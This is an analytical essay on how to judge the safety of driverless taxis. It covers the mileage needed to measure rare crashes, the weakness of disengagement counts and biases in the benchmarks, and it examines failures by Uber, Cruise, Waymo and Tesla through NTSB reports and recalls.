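Tesla's figure of nearly 2 million miles for its driverless taxis is a distance, not a crash rate. At the human crash rates in Waymo's benchmark, average drivers would be expected to have about three airbag crashes over that distance, but only 0.4 crashes with a serious injury. They would have about a two-in-three chance of having no serious-injury crashes, so a record without any would be very weak evidence that Tesla's taxis are safer. The comparison would also need a different benchmark because the taxis drive mainly on low-speed routes.

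### Why disengagement counts are weak evidence

Before automated cars had driven far enough to measure crashes, people often compared them by disengagements, the occasions when a test driver takes over or the software hands back control. California required companies to report these for years. The number that matters for safety, however, is

crashes avoided per mile = takeovers per mile × share of takeovers that prevented a crash

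A company whose drivers take over less often can still have the more dangerous cars. Suppose company A tells its drivers to wait until danger is imminent. They take over once every 20,000 miles, and one takeover in ten prevents a crash. Company B's drivers take over whenever they feel unsure, which is once every 2,000 miles, and only one takeover in a thousand prevents a crash. A's takeover rate is ten times lower, but without the drivers, A would have a crash every 200,000 miles and B every 2 million. A company can also lower its takeover rate by testing on easier roads.

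Engineers can partly solve this by simulating what would have happened if the driver hadn't taken over. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) did this for 6.1 million miles with trained drivers. The Waymo ran into the back of another vehicle in only one collision, a simulated one caused by the other driver cutting in and immediately braking. This method is much more informative than counting takeovers, but it relies on the simulator to predict how both cars would have moved.

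### How many miles it takes to measure a rare event

In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock asked how many miles automated cars would have to drive to show that they are safe. Their best-known result, as reported in *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, is that a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate is no higher than 1.09 per 100 million miles.

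If deaths occur at a rate of r per mile, the chance of having none in m miles is

P(0) = e^(−rm)

Kalra and Paddock calculate how far a fleet with a death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles would have to drive to have only a 5% chance of causing no deaths. At a rate of r deaths per mile, the chance of no deaths in m miles is e^(−rm). Since e^(−3) is about 0.05, rm must be about 3. Dividing 3 by the rate per mile, 0.0000000109, gives 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take twelve and a half years to cover this distance.

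Waymo's 271.3 million miles are almost enough, but that calculation assumes no deaths. After one death, a fleet would need about 435 million miles to support the same claim, and after two, about 578 million. Waymo doesn't report deaths separately from serious injuries, and says it hasn't driven far enough for a meaningful comparison. Its total also combines many software versions, so the current version has driven only part of that distance.

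The same formula shows how little we can infer about rare conditions from a good average. Suppose a fleet drives 200 million miles, 0.1% of them on roads with standing water. If it has no injury crashes in those 200,000 miles, we can be 95% confident only that its injury crash rate on such roads is below 3 in 200,000 miles, or one every 67,000 miles. That limit is about four times the average human rate in Waymo's benchmark (3.77 injury crashes per million miles). A driver with that average human rate would have a 47% chance of covering the same 200,000 miles without an injury crash.

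Even a serious weakness would be hard to spot in the fleet's average. If the cars crashed once every 67,000 miles in standing water, they would have three such crashes. At Waymo's current rate, the fleet would have about 134 injury crashes in total, so those three would be about 2% of them.

To show that its injury rate in standing water was no worse than the average human rate, the fleet would need to drive almost 800,000 miles in such water without an injury crash. With 0.1% of its driving in such water, it would have to drive almost 800 million miles in total. Showing the same for deaths would take 275 billion miles. People are probably more likely to crash in standing water too, so their crash rate there would be a fairer benchmark and might be easier to meet, but we would first have to know what it is.

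The average is still useful because it includes every rare condition that Waymo's cars have met. If those conditions had caused many serious injuries, the total would be higher than three. The average is the right figure for a passenger in Phoenix, but it becomes a poor guide when Waymo expands to a place where conditions that were rare in Phoenix are common.

### Studies of particular conditions

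The best-known study to compare crashes under different conditions is by Mohamed Abdel-Aty and Shengxuan Ding (2024). As Jang summarises it, they matched 2,100 crashes involving vehicles with automated driving or driver assistance against 35,113 crashes involving human drivers. The automated group did better in most situations, but its odds of a crash were 5.25 times as high as the human drivers' at dawn and dusk, and 1.98 times as high when turning.

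The dawn and dusk result may reflect a failure of perception in difficult light. But the study combined driverless cars with vehicles supervised by a person, so we can't tell which systems had the problem. It also compared crashes with other crashes rather than with miles driven, so the ratio would rise if companies did an unusually large share of their testing at dawn and dusk, even if their cars handled the light well. The systems in the study are now several years old.

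Jang's own study, from November 2026, restricts its main results to driverless cars but also lacks mileage data. It compares the mix of crash types in 576 driverless crashes from 2021 to 2024 with the mix in a national sample of police-reported crashes. The share of crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path was 0.23 to 0.46 times as large for driverless cars as in the national sample, depending on the definitions. The share of single-vehicle crashes was 0.19 to 0.56 times as large.

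These results are hard to reconcile with the earlier finding on turning, though Jang warns that the two studies answer different questions. An AI model assigned the crash types, and the federal data has no field to confirm which crashes involved turning across another vehicle's path, but the model would have to miss more than half of those crashes to explain the difference. Waymo accounts for 79% of the driverless crashes, so Jang's results are mainly about that company.

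Jacobs reports that a larger share of Waymo's crashes than of human crashes happened in the dark, which seems surprising for cars with lidar and radar. That share depends partly on how much of the driving is done in the dark. Suppose 45% of a robotaxi fleet's crashes happen in the dark, compared with 30% for people. If the fleet also does 45% of its driving in the dark, because many people take taxis home at night, its crash rate is the same in the dark as in daylight. Researchers would need Waymo's mileage by time of day to compare its actual rates.

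### How operating limits affect the figures

Where and when a company drives affects both its crash rate and what we can learn from that rate. Quartz (2026) notes that analysts have criticised Waymo's data for covering only urban roads it has mapped in advance. Within cities, the cars also tend to use slower streets. According to Jacobs, half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study were on roads with speed limits under 25 mph, compared with 8% of human crashes. Waymo's lower rate of severe crashes may therefore be partly due to its routes.

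Time of day probably biases the comparison in the other direction, against Waymo. Waymo says that crash rates are generally higher late at night, but its human benchmark uses annual mileage, which can't be broken down by hour. If its cars do more of their driving at night than people do, the benchmark understates how often people would crash if they drove the same hours.

When a company suspends its service in bad weather, its crash record leaves out dangerous conditions that the human benchmark still includes. Waymo has suspended its service in Atlanta because of flooding, according to a headline in Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026). The effect on the average is usually small. For example, if storms accounted for 1% of human miles and 3% of human crashes, leaving them out would lower the human rate in the IIHS study from 4.06 to 3.98 and shrink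 Waymo's advantage by less than one percentage point.

The effect on what we know about storms is much larger. A fleet that always stops in storms has no crashes and no miles in them, so its crash rate there is undefined. Stopping is a sensible way to protect passengers, although some may drive themselves home instead. Waymo says the cities in its data get very little snow, so its own figures and its human benchmark also can't show how its cars would compare with people on snowy roads.

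Regulators could improve the evidence by requiring companies to report miles by weather, light and type of road. This would help with common conditions such as rain and darkness, if researchers could also get mileage for human drivers in the same conditions. Nobody records how often people encounter rare conditions such as flooded underpasses and hand-held stop signs, so researchers have to learn about these mainly from individual failures.

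## How deployed cars have failed in unusual conditions

Automated cars keep detailed logs, so after a failure investigators can usually establish what the software detected, how it classified it and what the car did next. A car may fail to detect something, detect it but misread what it means for driving, or choose the wrong action despite having the right information. It may also lack a fallback that would have limited the harm. Individual cases show where in the system a failure started, but not how often cars fail.

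Two American agencies publish most of the evidence. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents independently and recommends changes. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the regulator, can make a company recall its vehicles, which for an automated car usually means updating the software. The law requires companies to report defects, so many of the documents in NHTSA's files were written by the companies and give their own explanation rather than an investigator's finding.

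### Uber in Tempe, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. A safety operator was sitting at the wheel. The NTSB published its findings in November 2019.

The car was travelling at about 44 mph, or 20 metres per second. Its radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was more than 100 metres away. Moderate braking would have stopped the car in about 50 metres, so the radar detected her well before the car needed to start braking.

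The software first classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, and kept switching between those labels before changing to "bicycle". It never classified her as a pedestrian, and the NTSB found that Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time the label changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions to forecast her path. Without them, it treated her as stationary when she was labelled an unknown object, and as travelling along her lane when she was labelled a vehicle or bicycle. A tracker that kept her past positions would have shown something crossing the road at walking pace, whatever its label.

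The software detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact. But Uber had programmed it to wait one second before any emergency manoeuvre, to stop the car from braking for false alarms. By then, even full braking could not have prevented the collision, and Uber had designed the system to give an alert and slow the car gently in such cases. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

The car's built-in emergency braking or its operator could still have helped, but Uber had switched off the emergency braking while its own software was driving, and the operator was looking at a phone. Volvo, which made the car, simulated 20 variations of the crash and found that its emergency braking would have prevented 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and Uber's weak safety procedures as a contributing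 factor.

This crash became famous for the changing labels, but they were only part of the problem. Uber's software misclassified Herzberg for more than four seconds. It then detected the danger clearly enough to act, but the delay before it acted used up most of the remaining time.

### Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then began to pull over with her trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. She survived with serious injuries.

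Exponent, an engineering consultancy hired by Cruise's lawyers, found that the software had classified the collision as a side impact, after which Cruise's cars were designed to move out of traffic. A camera on the left side showed the woman's legs, but the software did not keep track of her. Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed the software so that they would stay where they were after such a crash.

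Pulling over is a standard way to reach a minimal risk condition, but in this case it caused much of the harm. Choosing a fallback also depends on understanding the scene, so the choice can be wrong for the same reasons as the driving that came before it. A human driver who had just hit someone and could no longer see her would know she must still be close to the car.

Cruise's first report to NHTSA did not mention that its car had dragged a pedestrian. The company later admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report, and paid a $500,000 fine. Companies' accounts of their own failures are useful evidence, but they can be incomplete.

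### Waymo's cars and stopped school buses

The longest-running dispute over a driverless car's behaviour is about school buses, even though they are common, large and yellow, and run on fixed routes at predictable times. American drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has its stop arm out. On an undivided road, this usually applies to traffic in both directions.

NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, the first stage of a defect investigation, on 17 October 2025 after a driverless Waymo drove round a stopped bus in Georgia, passing close to children who were getting off. NHTSA concluded that there had probably been other cases, because Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week.

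Waymo cars had illegally passed school buses many times, mostly in Austin. The city's school district sent Waymo a letter listing 19 incidents since the start of the school year. In one, according to The Robot Report, a car passed a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the bus was still in the road. Five of the 19 happened after Waymo had assured the district that new software would solve the problem. The district asked Waymo to stop driving at the times when children were travelling, and Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, wrote to ask whether the company had done so. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that Waymo would not stop driving at those times because it considered its fixes sufficient.

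Waymo explained the failure in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with NHTSA on 10 December and which covers 3,067 vehicles. Its software has a feature that keeps cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025, Waymo released software with a new method for predicting what other road users intend to do. In some cases, a car stopped correctly for a school bus, but the software then wrongly classified the car as blocking the bus, and the car drove on to get out of the way while the stop arm was still out.

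Waymo's cars had therefore detected the bus and at first responded correctly. They then misjudged the bus driver's intentions, since a driver who has put the stop arm out is not trying to go anywhere. The failure came from combining the yielding feature, which had caused no known trouble before, with better predictions, which should normally make a car safer.

Waymo's validation layer, which is supposed to block illegal paths, should also have caught it. The recall report does not mention the layer, so we can't tell whether it had no rule for this law or relied on the same mistaken prediction as the planner.

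Waymo updated all the affected cars between 5 and 17 November 2025. The new software prioritizes staying stopped for a school bus over keeping out of its way. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions linked to the defect.

### After the school-bus fix

By early 2026 Austin had recorded at least 24 violations, at least four of them after the software update, according to Slashdot's *Waymo is Having a Hard Time Stopping For School Buses*, which summarises an article in The Verge. On 19 January a car drove past an extended stop arm while children waited to cross.

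In the best-documented case, on 12 January, a Waymo passed a school bus after a remote assistant wrongly told it that the bus had no active signals. The morning was clear and dry, and the bus had its lights flashing and two stop arms out. According to the NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the Waymo was the first vehicle to stop. Four human drivers passed the bus before the assistant answered, and a fifth followed the Waymo past it.

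This failure differed from the one in the recall, where the software determined that the car was blocking the bus. Here, the software could not identify with confidence something that a child could have identified, and the person who was supposed to resolve the uncertainty made the problem worse. The NTSB is still investigating why.

The school district's attempt to help retrain the cars also failed, *Wired* reported in March 2026. Koopman suspects that end-to-end training is the cause, because developers have to work out which data would remove an unwanted behaviour, but this is an outsider's guess. The recall report describes a more specific problem, a conflict between two priorities that engineers could identify and reorder. Later incidents may have had other causes, as the one on 12 January did.

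On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether an earlier recall solved the problem. The query covers 2,895 Waymo vehicles and will also examine what caused the later incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. NHTSA says that most of the incidents it has identified happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo finished installing the fix. The agency has closed its original evaluation. The query could lead NHTSA to demand a new recall, but it is not a finding that the first one failed.

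The number of incidents is uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) explains that NHTSA's document lists eight citations from Austin but the total is confidential. Reuters reported six violations in Atlanta, while Education Week (2026) reported nine since May 2025. If any of the nine date from May, they happened before Waymo released the software it blames.

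Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026. This is encouraging, but schools were closed for more than two months of that period, and a car can pass a bus illegally without being cited.

### How often people pass school buses

Human drivers often pass school buses illegally. Each spring, the national association of state school-transport directors asks bus drivers to count illegal passes on a single day. From the 2025 count, it estimated more than 39 million illegal passes over a school year. Americans drive about 3.3 trillion miles a year, so that is about 12 per million miles.

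For a rough comparison, Waymo's cars in Austin illegally passed a bus an estimated 7 to 15 times per million miles, assuming Austin accounted for 5% to 10% of the fleet's miles. The estimate is based on the first 19 incidents there, over about 13 weeks in which Waymo's whole fleet drove around 26 million miles.

That is close to the human average. The estimate is crude, partly because the human mileage includes long highway journeys where there are no school buses, which lowers the human rate. But Waymo's cars have far fewer injury crashes than people do, so if they were only about as good as people at stopping for school buses, they had a weakness that did not show up in their crash rate. Waymo's Safety Board also considered human rates before deciding to go ahead with the recall.

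The causes differ as well. People who pass a stopped bus are often impatient or not paying attention. Waymo's cars stopped, waited and then set off again, which might be more dangerous for a child who has seen the car stop and assumes it will stay there.

### Driving into deep water

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo in San Antonio came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. It slowed and drove in, and the water swept it away (The Washington Times, 2026). Nobody was hurt.

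Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (NHTSA, 2026) states that the car detected "potentially untraversable" water before it drove into a flood. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles with a defect: on faster roads, they might slow for such water without stopping. The software had enough information to avoid the flood but took the wrong action, whereas an overconfident network might have mistaken the flood for an ordinary wet road.

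Slowing down is the right response to a slippery road, but it does little good in deep water, because a car floats at any speed. A 2.2-tonne car with an underside of 4.7 by 1.9 metres displaces its own weight, and so begins to float, once the water is about 25 cm above the underside, or roughly 40 cm above the road. A current can push it sideways in shallower water.

The car did not know how deep the water was, so it had to weigh two risks. Let p be the chance that the water is too deep, H the harm from driving into deep water and S the harm from stopping. Stopping is better whenever

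pH > S

If H is 50 times S, the car should stop whenever p is above 2%. On a fast road S is higher, because another vehicle may hit the stopped car from behind. That might explain why the defect was limited to faster roads, but Waymo left the report's section on the cause blank, so this is only a guess.

The same day, Waymo restricted where and when its cars drive, using weather information and map changes to keep them away from fast roads that might flood. In *NHTSA's ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway (2026)*, a letter of 11 May, the regulator recorded that the permanent remedy was still under development and asked Waymo to file an amended report describing it. The restrictions reduce the risk but don't make the cars better at judging water, and they depend on forecasts and maps that identify the right roads.

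People make this mistake too, with far worse results. In June 2025, flash floods in San Antonio killed 13 people, most of them after water swept their vehicles off a road. Floods kill about 90 Americans in a typical year, and more than half of those who drown are in vehicles, which is roughly one vehicle death for every 70 billion miles driven. At that rate, we would expect about 0.004 deaths over Waymo's 271 million miles, so we can't conclude anything from the fact that none of its passengers has died this way. A fairer comparison would count every car that enters deep water, but nobody records how often people drive into it and get out unharmed.

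Many people who drive into floods know that deep water is dangerous, but they misjudge the depth or are in a hurry. General knowledge about floods therefore does not guarantee that a person or a car will make a good decision.

### Closed lanes on freeways

Waymo's other recall of 2026 involved at least two kinds of failure. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (NHTSA, 2026), which Waymo amended in July, covers 3,871 vehicles and describes 13 events.

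Six incidents took place in Phoenix, one on 11 April and five on 19 April. The cars drove past signs announcing that a ramp was closed and entered planned construction zones. Waymo says the cars did not recognise the signs. The software may have failed to detect them, or it may have detected them but not connected them with the ramp ahead. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' awareness of closures.

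The other seven events took place in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May, after those improvements. The cars drove between the cones marking a closed lane and entered lanes where work was under way. Waymo says the software failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding another hazard, or both. If it was avoiding another hazard, it may have recognised the cones but treated them as the lesser danger.

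Seven Waymos can easily make the same mistake in one region on one day because they run the same software, while seven human drivers would be unlikely to do so unless the cones were badly placed. But shared software also meant that if the cars arrived one after another, an alert from the first could have kept the rest away.

Waymo restricted freeway driving again on 19 May and decided on a recall on 8 June. It began installing new software on 16 June, started returning to freeways on 25 June and had updated every driverless car by 29 June. The remedy combines several of the approaches to unusual situations. The cars now recognise construction zones better, give them more weight relative to other hazards and slow down if they detect that they may be in one. Waymo also uses information about planned closures and lets remote assistants do more to help a car that has entered one.

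If Hatlestad is right that three cars later entered another closure, this was not enough. No official document has yet explained whether those cars made the same error or a new one.

Work zones are also hard for people. About 900 people a year die in crashes in American work zones, though few of those crashes involve a driver who missed a closure. Nobody counts how often people drive into closed lanes, so we can't say whether human drivers would have had more or fewer than Waymo's 13 events over the same distance.

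### A towed pickup and a running child

Two further cases are closer to ordinary traffic. In December 2023, a Waymo in Phoenix hit a pickup that a tow truck was pulling backwards and at an angle. A few minutes later, a second Waymo hit the same pickup. Nobody was hurt. Waymo said its software had wrongly predicted the pickup's movement because the pickup and tow truck were facing different ways. The company recalled the software on 444 cars.

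The cars had detected both the tow truck and the vehicle it was towing, but they had failed to account for the fact that a towed vehicle follows the tow truck regardless of which way it is facing. Of all these cases, this is the closest to the road worker's stop sign, because every object was familiar and only the combination was unusual.

In the other case, on 23 January 2026, a Waymo hit a child who ran into the road from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica. The child had minor injuries. According to NHTSA, it was drop-off time, and there were other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. NHTSA and the NTSB are both investigating.

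Waymo says the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact, and that its model of an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. If so, the car reacted faster than a person could have. But a careful person might have been driving more slowly in the first place. The speed at which a braking car hits something depends on the difference between the squares of its speeds, so over the same braking distance a car that began at about 16 mph would have stopped:

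√(17² − 6²) ≈ 15.9 mph

On Waymo's figures, driving about 1 mph slower would therefore have been enough. The investigators have not said whether the car should have been going slower. If they conclude that it should have, the car's mistake was that it reacted to the child but not to the crossing guard and the double-parked cars, which were signs that a child might appear.

### Tesla's cameras in glare and fog

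In October 2024, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of about 2.4 million Teslas equipped with FSD software. It had identified four crashes in which a car using the software entered an area where sun glare, fog or airborne dust reduced visibility. In one, in Arizona in November 2023, the car hit and killed a pedestrian.

NHTSA set out to examine whether the software can detect poor visibility and respond properly. A camera facing a low sun may record almost nothing of the road. A car can't use an understanding of people and traffic without an image, but it still needs to detect that it can't see. A dazzled driver notices at once and usually slows down.

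FSD (Supervised) is a driver-assistance system, so the driver is expected to take over when it fails. Glare makes this less reliable because the sun that blinds the camera may also blind the driver. The opening of the investigation did not establish that the software had caused the crashes. Four crashes also cannot show how FSD compares with people in glare, because nobody has published how many miles either drives in it.

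### Which failures better understanding could have prevented

The table classifies each case by its main failures. The judgments about understanding and simpler remedies are inferences from the official accounts, and investigators have not tested them.

| Case | Main failures | Would richer scene understanding have helped? | A simpler remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, Tempe | Meaning, action, fallback | Yes, by identifying a person crossing | Keep an object's past positions when its label changes, and leave Volvo's brakes on |
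| Cruise, San Francisco | Detection after the impact, fallback | Yes, by inferring where the woman was | Stay still after hitting a person |
| Waymo, towed pickup | Meaning | Yes, by recognising towing | Rely more on how a vehicle has been moving than on where it points |
| Waymo, school buses in autumn 2025 | Meaning, action | Yes, by recognising why the bus had stopped | Never move until the stop arm folds |
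| Waymo, school bus on 12 January 2026 | Meaning, remote help | Yes, by removing the need to ask | Require two assistants to agree |
| Waymo, flood | Action | Partly | Stop if the water may be too deep |
| Waymo, Phoenix ramps | Detection or meaning | Probably | Give the cars a list of planned closures |
| Waymo, Bay Area lanes | Meaning or action | Possibly | Treat a line of cones as a wall unless a person approves crossing it |
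| Waymo, Santa Monica | Possibly action | Possibly, through a lower speed | Slow down near schools at drop-off time |
| Tesla, poor visibility | Probably detection | Very little | Add other sensors, or slow down when the image is poor |

The case that self-driving cars need to understand the road is strongest for the Cruise incident, the towed pickup and the school buses in autumn 2025. In each, the car needed a piece of everyday knowledge: that people don't vanish, that a towed vehicle follows the tow truck, and that a bus with its stop arm out is waiting for children. Endsley calls this comprehension, and it doesn't depend on seeing farther or reacting faster.

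However, every case also has a simpler remedy, and several of these remedies are rules that an engineer could write quickly. Defenders of explicit structure and independent checks can fairly claim that a good rule would have stopped the school-bus violations with far less work than teaching a car what buses are for. Proponents of human-like reasoning can reply that these rules are obvious only in hindsight. Nobody at Waymo seems to have foreseen that a feature meant to make cars considerate around buses would send them past children, and a rule about stop arms will not help with the next unexpected combination of circumstances.

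Rules also create problems. A car that stays stopped after any contact with a person would block an ambulance after a harmless bump, and one that never crosses a line of cones would get stuck whenever a police officer waved it through. Someone must then write exceptions, or the car must call for help, as one did with the school bus on 12 January.

Understanding the road would not have prevented every failure. Uber's software recognised the danger 1.2 seconds before the crash, but a programmed delay took up one second of that time. In Austin, five human drivers passed the bus even though they presumably knew what a stop arm means. A system with the same understanding would also have passed the bus if it gave the rules as little weight as they did.

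Uber's car, the Waymo in San Antonio and the Waymos that stopped for school buses had all detected what mattered, so detection was the main problem less often than the dispute over lidar and cameras might suggest. But most of these cases come from Waymo, whose cars have more kinds of sensor than Tesla's and have driven far more miles without a human driver. A fleet that relies only on cameras could have a different mix of failures.
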